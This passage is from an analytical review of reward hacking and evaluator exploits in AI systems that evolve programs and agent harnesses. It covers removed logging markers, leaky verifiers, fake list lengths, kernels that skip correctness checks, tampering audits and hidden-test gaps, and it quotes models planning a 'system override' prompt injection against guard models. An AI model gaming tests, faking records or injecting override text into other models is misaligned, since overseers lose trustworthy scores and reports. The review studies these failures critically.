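| Ask for a structured log that keeps the markers | Some removals continue | Removals mostly stop |

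This would take far less compute than another full run, since it needs only the proposal step and a check of whether the markers survive. It would show which explanation fits these two models better, though not what happened in the original run.

### One variant in 150 rounds

This is a single case, but it shows that two models with fixed weights can produce a working exploit within two edits of the starting agent, against an instruction and without seeing the checking code. That is a serious concern for anyone building an evaluator that reads records written by the agent under test.

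A single case is much weaker evidence of how likely such an exploit is. Suppose the variant made in each round had a 1% chance of breaking the markers by accident. If the variants were independent, the chance of at least one such accident in 150 rounds would be 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%. With a 2% chance per variant, it would be 95%. The true figure is unknown, but a search this long could produce one such case even if the model had no inclination to cheat.

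One in 150 also shouldn't be read as an estimate of the rate, because other cases could have gone unnoticed. A perfect score attracts attention, and the exploit came to light only because someone read node 114's code. Sakana AI rightly credits the archive's traceable record of changes for making this easy. But a variant that removed the markers and then lost points for not using tools would have looked like an ordinary mediocre agent. Zhang and colleagues do not report checking every variant in the run for missing markers, though the stored code would make that fairly simple.

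Chance could explain how the edit arose, and selection explains little more. The exploit first appeared in node 114, so no ancestor had benefited from it, and selection could at most have influenced which parent was chosen. If the usual storage rule applied, the archive kept node 114 because it could still edit code, and would have kept it even with a score of zero.

If the DGM's ban on using perfect scorers as parents applied to the hallucination score, node 114 could have no descendants. A variant with a less complete exploit might have spread more. If Zhang and colleagues halved the scores to fit the DGM's usual scale of 0 to 1, a variant that reached 1.67 out of 2 by cheating could still have become a parent, and before it had any children, its selection weight would have been close to the maximum.

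## Evaluator exploits reported by users of program-evolving systems

Users of AlphaEvolve often report exploits, even though its programs cannot edit their evaluator and have no harness or log to tamper with. In most of the reported cases, the scoring code measured something slightly different from what the users wanted, and a search through thousands of programs found some that exploited the difference.

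### Impossible scores in mathematics

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, they describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. The typical causes they name are a leaky verifier, which tests a condition only approximately, and a cheap language model that gives unreliable answers during scoring. Their accounts of individual experiments contain four clear cases.

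Georgiev and colleagues encountered an exploit in the first problem they tried with AlphaEvolve. The aim was to find a function f that makes the smallest value of ∫ f(x)f(x + t) dx, for shifts t between 0 and 1, as large as possible relative to (∫ |f(x)| dx)². Mathematicians had already proved that this ratio cannot exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scoring code estimated the integrals numerically. The search always produced a highly irregular function that exploited the numerical method and got an impossibly high score. Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only bounded step functions with a fixed step size. Such a function is constant on each step, so a program can calculate its integrals exactly.

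Another case concerned graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. Each edge density has a minimum possible triangle density, and these minimums form a known curve. Each program had to supply 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted them by edge density and triangle density, joined the plotted points with straight lines, and gave a higher score for a smaller area under the lines. But parts of the true curve bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on such a part runs below the curve, through combinations of densities that no graph has. The search placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and reached an area smaller than the true minimum. When the researchers replaced the straight lines with a bound that holds between the points, the search converged on the correct curve.

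The users had deliberately told AlphaEvolve only that it had to produce 100 lists of numbers, not which problem it was solving. Unless the models guessed the problem, they had no information showing that their solution was invalid, so this exploit probably involved no intention to cheat.

Both exploits were easy to spot because a theorem limits how good a valid score can be. This check is weaker for open problems. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, but the best proven upper limit is 868, so a false score of 700 would not have contradicted any theorem.

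### A check with gaps

A small example shows how a leaky verifier fails. Suppose that a function must be at least 0 everywhere between 0 and 1, but the evaluator checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Consider

f(x) = 1 − 2 sin²(10πx)

At every checked point, x = k/10 for some whole number k. The sine of kπ is 0, so f(x) = 1 and the function passes. Halfway between neighboring checked points, the sine is 1 or −1, so its square is 1 and f(x) = −1. The function is negative on half of the interval.

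Now suppose the score rewards a low average value. A non-negative function cannot have an average below 0, but 1 − c sin²(10πx) passes the same eleven checks for every value of c, and its average is 1 − c/2. With c = 1,000, the average is −499. Once a program contains such a function, its descendants can improve their scores without limit by raising c.

A finer grid only changes which function passes, since 1 − 2 sin²(Nπx) passes a check at N equal intervals. Random points work better against this function. Each has an even chance of landing where it is negative, so eleven points would all miss only about once in 2,000 attempts. But they would usually miss a function that is negative only in one very narrow interval.

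A reliable check needs some information about how f behaves between the points. If f cannot change by more than L per unit of x, it cannot fall by more than 0.05L between a checked point and the nearest midpoint. A check that requires f to be at least 0.05L at every checked point is then reliable. The function above changes by up to 20π, or about 63, per unit, so it would need a value of about 3.1 at each checked point, but its value there is only 1.

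Reliable checks tend to be slow, which is a problem when a search tests thousands of programs. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues explored the trade-off between a fast but exploitable verifier that used rounded arithmetic and a slower one that used exact fractions. For another, they searched with a coarse set of sample points and then checked the results on a finer set. Checking afterwards protects the published result, but an exploit may already have misdirected much of the search.

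### Cheap models in the scoring loop

Georgiev and colleagues also let evolved programs question language models. In one game, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It earned 1,000 units for a correct answer, lost 1 unit each time it requested the function's value at a point, and lost 10 each time it asked an "oracle" a simple question. The oracle was a language model that was given the function and instructed not to reveal it. Scoring one program took hundreds of oracle calls, so the researchers could afford only a very cheap model.

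Some questions led the oracle model to begin its reply by stating the function, for example by saying that it was easy to decide whether 1/(x+6) was periodic. The best programs got the oracle to do this as quickly as possible. The researchers closed the loophole by restricting the oracle to "yes" or "no", but it still got many of the harder questions wrong.

They also invented a logic puzzle about three guards, with a cheap language model playing each one. An angel always tells the truth, a devil always lies, and a gatekeeper is truthful only about the prize behind Door A. The program asks two yes-or-no questions and opens one of three doors, which hide $0, $100 and $110. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should win $110 every time. The strategy averaged only $83, because the guards' model could not reliably answer questions of the form "If I were to ask you whether…, would you say yes?"

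Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve's models then proposed prompt injection, which is text written to override another model's instructions. Their notes include the phrase "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". The final program announced a system override, ordered the guard to tell the truth, and averaged $110.

Here the models' output included their plan, evidence of a kind missing from the published account of the Darwin Gödel Machine's removed markers. But the evaluator paid $83 for a perfect strategy, which gave the models a reason to look for a trick. The final score was exactly what an honest solution deserved, so comparing it with the maximum would not have exposed the exploit. Someone had to read the program to see that it no longer solved the puzzle, because a devil who always lies would not obey an order to stop.

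### A list with a false length

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who ran over 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months on problems they chose. The paper describes exploits as a frequent failure pattern. One participant reported that AlphaEvolve had invented a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length".

Python, the language of these programs, makes it fairly easy for a program to misreport the length of a list it returns. The program can define its own type of list, and Python's `len()` function runs code belonging to that type, so it can return 1,000 for a list of ten items. If the evaluator rewards long lists, the score rises. Protecting the scoring code doesn't prevent this, because the program supplies the code that measures length. An evaluator can avoid the problem by accepting only plain data, such as a text file of numbers, and counting the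 items itself.

The AlphaEvolve team had added a critique agent, a language model that reviews an experiment's set-up before the run starts. Its prompt lists exploits the team already knew about. According to the paper, the agent was effective at finding common exploits in advance, but others still emerged during runs. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". A review before the run cannot examine programs that do not yet exist. The paper reports no comparison of experiments with and without the critique agent, and acknowledges limited evidence of how well its tools work.

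The mathematicians often started with a short exploratory run, looked at what it produced, and restarted with a corrected evaluator. Because a single program could exceed 1,000 lines, they mostly judged progress by scores, pictures and the mathematical objects the programs built.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In an earlier case, an exploit survived until publication. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presented a Sakana AI system that evolves CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. Language models translate an operation from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, into a kernel, then rewrite the kernel to make it faster. The evaluator compares the kernel's output with PyTorch's and measures how long the kernel takes to run.

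Lange and colleagues tested the system on 250 operations. They reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's own for 186 of them, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times among those 186. For a few operations, they reported speed-ups of 50 times or more.

Sakana AI released the kernels, and an outside user examined some of them. Clark reported in *Import AI 401*, a newsletter about AI research, that some were bogus. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Such an exploit can be very simple. If the evaluator gives a kernel memory that still holds PyTorch's answer, the kernel can do nothing and still pass the comparison. Sakana AI acknowledged the problem, apologised, and said that it had strengthened the evaluation code and would revise the paper and its results.

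Clark does not say how many kernels were affected. A few bogus kernels would hardly change a median, but they could account for the largest speed-ups, since a kernel that skips its work can run faster than any kernel that does it.

The system's design could also have helped an exploit spread. When the models write new kernels, they receive up to five earlier ones that passed the correctness check, sorted from slowest to fastest. A bogus kernel that passed would probably rank as the fastest and come last, as the best example. Successful kernels also go into an archive that supplies examples for related operations, so an exploit could pass from one task to another. Researchers could test whether this happened using the release, which contained more than 17,000 kernels described as verified.

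### When one false score takes over

How far an exploit spreads within a run depends on how the system uses scores to choose parents. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) warn that a single inflated score can dominate parent selection, fill the population with useless descendants and make the rest of the search almost meaningless. Their system, Vesper, is similar to AlphaEvolve and uses coding agents to write the changes.

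The test task was to fit 26 circles into a unit square and maximize the sum of their radii. The best known packings score about 2.636. Vesper divides its programs into five islands of up to five programs each. It takes 70% of parents from the top fifth by score and 30% from the rest.

Suppose that an island contains four honest programs that score 2.6 and one exploit. If Vesper applies its rule within each island, the top fifth is a single program. The table compares this rule with two others:

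| Rule for choosing parents | Exploit's chance with a false score of 3 | With a false score of 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% | 20% |
| In proportion to score | 22% | Almost 100% |
| Vesper's rule | 70% | 70% |

Selecting by rank limits the damage from an absurd score, but a slightly inflated score that reaches the same rank is rewarded just as much. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula gives inflated scores less of an advantage, since even a near-perfect score gives an agent only about twice the selection weight of one that scores 50% and has the same number of children.

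Vesper's remedy is to review each program after the evaluator has scored it. A separate agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Flagged programs cannot become parents. Ishibashi and colleagues ran each combination of settings twice, with the same total budget of tokens:

| Model writing the programs | Access to records of earlier trials | Programs per run, with review | Share flagged | Best valid score with review | Best valid score without review |
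|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Without review, GPT-5.2-Codex produced programs with scores above 10 billion. These scores could not be valid, because the circles' total area cannot exceed the square's, which limits the sum of their radii to about 2.88. The researchers discarded scores above 3 before reporting the best valid result.

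The paper says that review improved the results for GPT-5.2-Codex, but in its figures the reviewed runs tie in one comparison and do worse in the other. The unreviewed runs found excellent packings despite the enormous false scores, perhaps because the exploits appeared late or did not reach some islands. Exploits could plausibly take over parent selection, but these runs do not demonstrate it because the paper does not trace the exploits' descendants.

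Ishibashi and colleagues also conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, but the evidence is thin because it comes from two models on one task. The reviewer was always GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, which may have been poor at recognising exploits by the same model, and the paper reports no human check of its verdicts. However, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's unreviewed runs contained no impossible scores, which fits the finding that it produced few exploits or none.

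The flagged programs could not become parents, so most of the later ones were probably new exploits rather than inherited ones, though some may have descended from exploits that the reviewer missed. Such a filter also shapes selection, because the exploits it misses keep their high scores and can have offspring.

### Google's advice to users

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises AlphaEvolve users on scores that can be exploited. If the score adds up several parts, the search may raise one and ignore the others. Google recommends reducing the weight of the favored part, which may take two or three trial runs. If the score subtracts a penalty for breaking a rule, breaking it may still raise the score. For example, when a violation gains 10 points and the penalty is 2, any penalty weight below 5 leaves a net gain. Google recommends a much larger weight and, if that fails, an explicit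 instruction that such solutions are invalid whatever their score.

Rejecting every invalid solution would remove any benefit from submitting one, but it can make the search harder. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues could have counted the touching cylinders and rejected invalid arrangements. They got better results from a score based on the distances between cylinders, which also rewarded near misses. They then had to require all contacts to lie within a limited region, because rounding errors could give nearly parallel cylinders a good score.

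The third risk is that a program finds inputs for which the evaluator returns an artificially high score. For this, Google Cloud advises fixed random seeds and a test of the winning programs on held-out data after the run. It also recommends five general precautions:

- Search the program's code for forbidden commands, such as those that run other code or inspect the system.
- Confirm that the code outside the editable blocks has not changed.
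- Run the program twice on the same input and compare the outputs.
- Be suspicious of a program that finishes within microseconds, since it has probably hard-coded the answer.
- Keep the scoring logic in a separate file that the language model cannot see.

These precautions are sensible, but the first four would probably not have stopped the list with a false length. A program can define such a list inside its editable block, without forbidden commands, and get the same result every time. The function that dips between grid points would pass too. Hiding the scoring logic may make some exploits less likely, as Zhang and colleagues' experience with hidden checking functions suggests. It cannot rule them out, because the search still receives the scores and can favor changes that raise them. Testing the winners at new points would catch the grid exploit, but only after the search had used up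 its budget.

### Many cases, few rates

These reports show that exploits occur across different evaluators and different companies' models. AlphaEvolve uses Google's models, Vesper used OpenAI's, and the AI CUDA Engineer combined models from several companies. The tasks ranged from graph theory to code for graphics chips.

The reports are much weaker evidence of how often exploits happen. Four clear cases in a study of 67 problems do not establish a 6% exploit rate. Two came from additional experiments with language models, and some evaluators had safeguards from the start. The researchers also did not report a systematic search for exploits, so small, believable ones may have gone unnoticed.

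The study of 11 mathematicians could have provided a better estimate, because its researchers logged every experiment's evaluator and tree of programs. They would still have had to decide whether to count programs, experiments or newly invented exploits. These counts would be very different, because one exploit may have thousands of descendants within a run, and a mathematician may restart the same experiment several times before closing a loophole. Vesper's figures do have a denominator, but they depend on an unverified reviewer and cover only one task.

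These programs are also not agents, so an exploit in one of them is not a misaligned disposition. The graph exploit disappeared once the researchers corrected the area calculation, and nothing suggests that it left a tendency to exploit other evaluators. The prompt injections against the guards are more informative, because they show that AlphaEvolve's models will openly plan an attack on the scoring set-up when honest attempts stop producing gains. But that is evidence about those models in an artificial puzzle, where tricking a guard might have seemed part of the game. Showing that a disposition had evolved would require an agent that carries the same behaviour into tasks with a different evaluator.

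## What an audit of released archives found

People found most of the known exploits by noticing a score that looked wrong or by reading the right piece of code. Wang and colleagues searched more systematically. They took the released main runs of four systems that improve agents and one that automates research. GPT 5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then read the change made in each iteration and listed any edits it considered "harness tampering". Luna flagged most iterations in three of the five systems. How serious this is depends on what counts as tampering and how often Luna was wrong.

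### What counts as tampering

The paper opens with an example of a large, mostly harmless change to a harness, in which two lines overwrite the agent's accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. Wang and colleagues describe tampering as a change that makes a variant look better without making it more capable, or that breaks a rule the harness should follow, such as staying within its permissions.

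Each finding gets two labels. The first describes what the affected code does, which may be running a variant, evaluating it, choosing between variants, recording results, or passing material on to later iterations. The second identifies which of seven obligations the code breaks. The code should follow procedures, respect access limits, leave protected files intact, and credit results to the right source. Its measurements should support the conclusions drawn from them, its records should match what happened, and nothing required should be missing. The overwritten accuracy would count as a recording problem because the saved number no longer matches the result.

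An auditor should be able to assign both labels by comparing the code before and after the change, without considering intent or benefit. This makes the category much wider than evaluator exploits, since a careless edit that lowers the score can still count as tampering.

### Flagged iterations

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Total findings | Findings per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
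| ADAS | 84.6% | 145 | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 425 | 0.94 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 166 | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 17 | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 21 | 0.18 |

AFlow searches for good workflows, which are sequences of model calls for a given kind of task. ScientistOne, the automated-research system, does not evolve a harness, but its agents edit their own workspaces and shared settings. Wang and colleagues include it as a borderline case.

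The DGM's findings tend to occur together in the same iteration. Its figures imply about 141 audited iterations, 89 of which had findings, with an average of nearly two each.

In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concern evaluation. These edits should not have touched the code that set the official scores, because Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluation procedure fixed in their main experiments. They may concern the tools that hyperagents wrote to track their own results. Luna could also have labelled some changes to the agent's ordinary work as evaluation, because two of the four tasks, reviewing papers and grading mathematics, consist of making judgements.

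In the DGM, 30% of the findings concerned recording, which includes logging. The edit that removed node 114's markers also changed recording, but it came from a side experiment that the audit probably didn't cover. In ADAS, the most common category was code that runs the agent, with 42% of the findings.

These breakdowns are rough. When Wang and colleagues tested Luna on tampering they had planted, it found the edit and named the right role in 40% of cases, and found the edit and named the right obligation in 46%. Among the edits it found, it got the role right a little over half the time and the obligation right about three-fifths of the time.

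### No evidence of malice

Zhang and colleagues write in the DGM paper that they "found no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior" in the agents. The audit flags 63% of the DGM's iterations, but the two findings can both be right because code can break one of the seven obligations without being malicious.

The fourth modification in the DGM's best SWE-bench agent deals with conversations that grow too long for the model. The harness has the model summarise the older messages, then continues with the summary and the two latest messages. According to a comment in the code, tool results are kept as they are for accuracy, but the code copies only plain text into the summary request, so older tool results stored in their own format are lost. If the summary fails, the harness silently drops everything except the first message and the last two.

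An auditor could reasonably say this code misdescribes what it does and loses information it should keep, though a programmer would probably call it a useful feature with a bug. It doesn't look malicious, and losing tool results seems unlikely to raise a score. Luna may or may not have flagged this edit, but the edit fits the definition.

"Harmful" is harder to reconcile with the audit than "malicious", because a false record can do harm whatever the reason for it. But the statement covers only what Zhang and colleagues found. They monitored scores and code changes, and checked logs and edits for answers tailored to particular tests. They don't describe searching for the much wider range of flaws that the audit covers.

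### How many flags could be false alarms?

Nobody knows which edits in the real runs were tampering, so Wang and colleagues made test cases from recorded changes in HyperAgents, the DGM and AFlow. They had another OpenAI model, GPT 5.6 Sol, add one to five pairs of edits to each change. In each pair, one edit broke an obligation and the other was a harmless edit in the same place that appeared to serve the same purpose.

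Luna caught 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the planted harmless edits. An error rate of 6.3% sounds low, but one iteration can contain many edits, and a single false alarm is enough to flag all of it. If an iteration contains n harmless edits and Luna's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.063)^n

This comes to 48% for 10 edits and 62% for 15. So if a typical DGM iteration contained 15 harmless edits and no tampering, Luna would still have flagged nearly as many iterations as it did.

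The number of findings provides a second estimate. Suppose that each DGM iteration contains b harmless edits and t real violations on average. Luna should then report 0.063b + 0.749t findings per iteration. It reported 1.18, so any assumption about b gives an estimate of t:

| Harmless edits per iteration | Iterations flagged through false alarms alone | False findings per iteration | Estimated real violations per iteration |
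|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 48% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 15 | 62% | 0.95 | 0.31 |

With about 19 harmless edits per iteration, false alarms would account for all the findings.

The DGM paper prints the changes that led to its best agents, which gives some idea of how many edits a change contains. The six changes behind the best SWE-bench agent contain 10, 8, 8, 4, 8 and 3 blocks of altered code, or just under seven on average. If each block counts as one edit, false alarms alone would flag about 35% of such changes, and the estimate of real violations would be about one per iteration. But one block can contain several edits, and the largest block in the sixth change rewrites much of the agent's main function. Other changes in the run may also have been larger or smaller than these six.

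AFlow's rate is the easiest to explain as error, since three harmless edits per iteration would be enough to produce it. HyperAgents would need about 20 and ADAS about 29. An ADAS agent is a single function, so 29 edits seems like a lot, although the meta agent writes the whole function from scratch each time.

These calculations probably overstate the false alarms. The harmless edits in the test were designed to resemble tampering, so they often involved sensitive things like scores and logs. Luna may be less likely to flag an ordinary edit, such as a new option for viewing part of a file, but the test measured false alarms only on the planted edits. Luna's errors may also cluster in certain changes, which would make it wrongly flag fewer iterations than the formula predicts.

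Luna probably also missed some real tampering. Real violations may be more ambiguous than planted edits, which have to break an obligation clearly enough to serve as test cases. If Luna caught much less than 74.9% of the real violations, the true number would be higher than the table suggests.

Wang and colleagues also manually inspected a sample of Luna's findings on real changes. This is the most direct check, but they report no error rate from it in the main text.

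A second audit with a more cautious model could narrow the range considerably. In the same test, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash caught 24.8% of the planted tampering and flagged 0.2% of the harmless edits. If DGM averages about seven harmless edits and one real violation per iteration, Gemini should report roughly 37 findings in the 141 iterations. If the averages are 15 harmless edits and 0.31 violations, it should report about 15. These estimates assume that Gemini is as accurate on real edits as on planted ones. The audit would be cheap, since the whole localisation test, with about 1,800 samples, cost about $15 with Gemini and $8 with Luna.

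### Findings in the winning lineages

Wang and colleagues also traced the ancestry of the best agent in each run and counted the findings still present in it. The final best agents carried 5.2 findings on average in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the DGM. The averages were 1.0 for ScientistOne and 0.3 for AFlow, whose runs were much shorter. The released ADAS files don't contain enough information to reconstruct a lineage.

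In HyperAgents and the DGM, some of the findings appeared within the first ten iterations and persisted through runs of 80 to 100. Wang and colleagues rightly take this as a reason to audit such systems early. Concluding that the flagged edits helped their variants win would require comparing those variants with the rest of the archive.

If selection favoured flagged edits, the modifications in the winning lineage should contain more findings than the average modification. The DGM paper makes it possible to check this, because it prints six modifications leading to the best SWE-bench agent and four leading to the best Polyglot agent. The audit's average of 3.5 probably covers these two runs, since its 141 iterations would fit into two runs of 80 but fall far short of four. That makes seven findings in ten modifications:

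| | Modifications | Findings | Findings per modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two winning lineages | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| All audited DGM iterations | about 141 | 166 | 1.18 |

Ten average modifications would have contained about 12 findings, so the winning lineages had fewer than expected. This is no evidence that selection favoured the flagged edits.

It is also weak evidence that selection worked against them. If findings occurred independently at the average rate, ten modifications would contain seven or fewer about one time in ten. The two rows also don't count quite the same thing, because the lineage figure leaves out findings that a later modification removed, while the overall figure includes every finding when it first appears.

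The overall figure probably also includes variants that the DGM discarded because they could no longer edit code. Nearly half of the new variants in the SWE-bench run were in this group. If their changes were larger or more careless than usual, they would raise the overall average, and the gap might reflect the removal of broken agents rather than the choice of parents. A fairer comparison would cover only the variants that entered the archive and count every finding at the point where it appeared.

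For HyperAgents, the comparison depends on how long the winning lineages were. At the average of 0.94 findings per iteration, a lineage would accumulate 5.2 findings in five to six modifications, assuming later edits removed none. If the winning lineages were longer than that, they had fewer findings per iteration than average.

Many early edits would survive even if parents were chosen at random, so their survival doesn't show that they were useful either. If every variant stays in the archive and each new one gets a random parent from all earlier agents, including the initial one, the chance that the kth variant is an ancestor of a given later one is 1/(k + 1). That is one in two for the first variant and one in 11 for the tenth. By these odds, the 80th variant would have an average of about five modifications in its lineage, two of them from the first ten rounds. At the DGM's average rate,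 those two would introduce 2.4 findings.

A lineage selected for its scores can also become less inclined to game tests. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured reward hacking on a kind of task not used for selection and found that it fell from 55% in the initial agent to 32% in a late descendant. The measurements don't show which rewrites caused the drop, but they are a reason not to assume that harmful traits accumulate just because the score doesn't penalise them.

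### Flaws carried along with useful edits

A flawed edit can spread because it arrived with a useful one. This resembles genetic hitchhiking, in which a gene becomes common because it lies close to a beneficial one on the same chromosome. In sexually reproducing species, chromosomes exchange segments, which can eventually separate the two genes. The DGM has no such exchange, so a flaw stays in the lineage until a later edit happens to remove it.

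Two variants from the DGM's SWE-bench run, nodes 6 and 24, show how strong this effect could be. Both were meant to let the agent edit files more precisely. Node 6 added new options to the existing editing command and scored 23.3%. Node 24 replaced the command with one that swaps a single passage of text, and scored 40.5%. If neither had children yet, the DGM's formula made node 24 about 4.3 times as likely as node 6 to become a parent. Zhang and colleagues describe an "explosion of innovations" built on node 24.

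A flaw introduced in node 24 would have spread much further than the same flaw in node 6 because it would have been inherited alongside better modifications. Even a flaw that lowered node 24's score by one percentage point would have reduced its selection weight by only 7%. Two earlier modifications in node 24's ancestry, one that checks whether a proposed fix changes any real source code and another for viewing part of a file, spread in the same way.

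The best Polyglot agent contains a flaw that seems to have survived this way. The agent's first modification lets it attempt a task up to three times and learn from the results of earlier attempts. Zhang and colleagues list repeated attempts among the DGM's useful discoveries. But the same modification also counts test results crudely. It records a pass wherever the letters "ok" appear in the output, including in "not ok", which it also records as a failure. If seven tests pass and three fail in this format, it records ten passes and three failures.

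A comment beside the counting code describes it as a simple example that might need more sophisticated parsing, so the model was hardly hiding anything. The mistake also has little obvious value as an exploit, because the agent treats an attempt as successful only if the test program itself reports success, and the benchmark runs its own tests for the official score. The wrong count mainly misinforms the model before its next attempt.

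This would still fit the audit's definition, because a number labelled "passed" that includes failures is not a valid measurement. The fourth modification added better counting for Python, JavaScript and Rust, but kept the old method for other languages and as a fallback when the new one finds no results. The final best agent therefore still has the flaw, three modifications after it first appeared.

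## Tests of evolved agents on tasks that did not select them

The code in an archive can show that a flaw exists and that later variants inherited it, but not how the finished agent behaves on other tasks. To measure that, researchers need a held-out test, one that played no part in selecting the agent, such as a second benchmark run only after the search has ended.

A held-out test gives stronger evidence than an exploit found in a log. People searching a log find only what they recognise as cheating. A held-out test measures every agent the same way and gives a rate that researchers can compare with the rate for the agent's ancestor. It can also reveal an exploit that nobody has spotted in the code, because a gain from gaming one evaluator should mostly disappear under another. A gain from luck should disappear too, which matters when a search has picked the best of 80 noisy scores.

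### The DGM on a second benchmark

Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from the DGM's SWE-bench run and tested it on Polyglot, then did the reverse with the best agent from a Polyglot run:

| Agent | Score on the full Polyglot benchmark | Score on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| Best agent from the SWE-bench run | 28.9% | 50.0% |
| Best agent from the Polyglot run | 30.7% | 24.5% |

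Of Polyglot's 225 exercises, the starting agent solved 32, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 65, and the agent evolved on Polyglot itself solved 69. The SWE-bench agent's gain of 33 exercises is far too large to be chance. That agent probably also had to work with an unfamiliar model, since it evolved using Claude and the other Polyglot scores come from OpenAI's o3-mini.

The result is even more impressive when the 50 exercises that guided the Polyglot search are excluded. The Polyglot agent solved 19 of those 50 exercises (38%). If it solved the same number of them in the full test, it solved 50 of the other 175 (28.6%). Evolving on Polyglot therefore seems to have been no better than evolving on SWE-bench for new exercises. The higher score on the 50 could have arisen without gaming. An agent with a long-run success rate of 28.6% on such exercises will typically score six points above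 or below that on a sample of 50, and the search picked the highest scorer from many agents.

Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The Polyglot agent gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench, which would be nine tasks out of 200, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements reflect "general skill acquisition rather than overfitting". That seems right for most of the gain in the SWE-bench run. Answers tailored to SWE-bench tasks, or a trick that worked only on its test programs, would not have doubled the score on Polyglot.

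The transfer doesn't fully rule out exploits. The SWE-bench score rose by 30 points, and a few of those could have come from an exploit without changing the Polyglot result. Both benchmarks also grade code by running tests, so an agent that got better at writing code just good enough to pass the likely tests would gain on both. A flaw that doesn't affect the score, such as the miscounted test results in the best Polyglot agent, would not show up on either.

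Zhang and colleagues also swapped the model inside the SWE-bench agents. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%, and with o3-mini the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The evolved harness therefore also helped models that were not used to evolve it. But these tests used SWE-bench again, so they give little evidence about whether the harness had adapted to the benchmark.

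### A flat result on Terminal-Bench

A gain can also carry over to other tasks because the evolved agent uses more compute. The DGM's useful discoveries included making several attempts at a task and choosing between them, while the starting agent made only one. More attempts help on almost any benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues did not give the starting agent the same amount of compute.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested this objection on a newer system, Agentic Harness Engineering. It rewrote a harness over five rounds to do better on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out from a command line. The obvious alternative is to leave the harness alone and try each task five times. These are the averages for three models, scored on the same tasks that guided the rewriting:

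| Method | Tests available | Tests not available |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| Evolved harness, one attempt | 69.7% | 67.4% |
| Original harness, best of five attempts | 82.0% | 72.3% |

The 82.0% overstates how well repeated attempts would work in practice, because it relies on the tests to identify the successful attempt, and a user with a new problem usually has no such tests. In the right-hand column, the model had to choose among its own attempts, and repeated attempts still did better than evolution.

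They then split the tasks. The system evolved a harness on 45, and they chose the best version using 10 more and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. One model gained 1.2 points, one lost 1.4 and one did not change. Two runs of 34 tasks make 68 attempts, so the gain and the loss each amount to about one attempt.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues interpret this as severe overfitting, in which revisions encode shortcuts for particular tasks. The evidence for that is weak, because there was hardly any improvement to lose. The evolved harness had gained only 2.1 points on the tasks used for evolution when scored on a single attempt. A simpler explanation is that five rounds of rewriting produced little of value. The test could also have missed a modest gain, because the average change has a margin of error of about nine points either way if the attempts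 are treated as independent.

This is consistent with the DGM's transfer result. The DGM's starting agent had crude tools and low scores, whereas on Terminal-Bench, newer models already solved two-thirds of the tasks with only a shell, which left less room for a better harness to help. Rewriting the harness did help where there was more room to improve. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could revise the harness as it played, with the same limit on actions. But it revised the harness separately for each game, so the experiment didn't test transfer. The Terminal-Bench study does show that a comparison with the starting agent needs equal computing on both sides, which the DGM's comparison lacked.

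### Gains that disappear under a hidden test

All these scores measure skill. An agent could become both more skilled and more inclined to game its tests, so exploits need to be measured separately.

Weco AI, a company that builds AI research agents, has developed one that compares two scores for the same piece of work. The agent can see one of them and tries to raise it, and the other stays hidden until it has finished. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, applied this to 30 programming projects, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. For a database, the visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden ones combine features in a single query. The written specification calls for both. The measure is

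gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests differed. Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores, though no model's gap reached zero, and longer searches did not reliably close the gaps. The gaps also tended to be larger on larger projects. In one extreme case, an agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up the answers to the visible tests.

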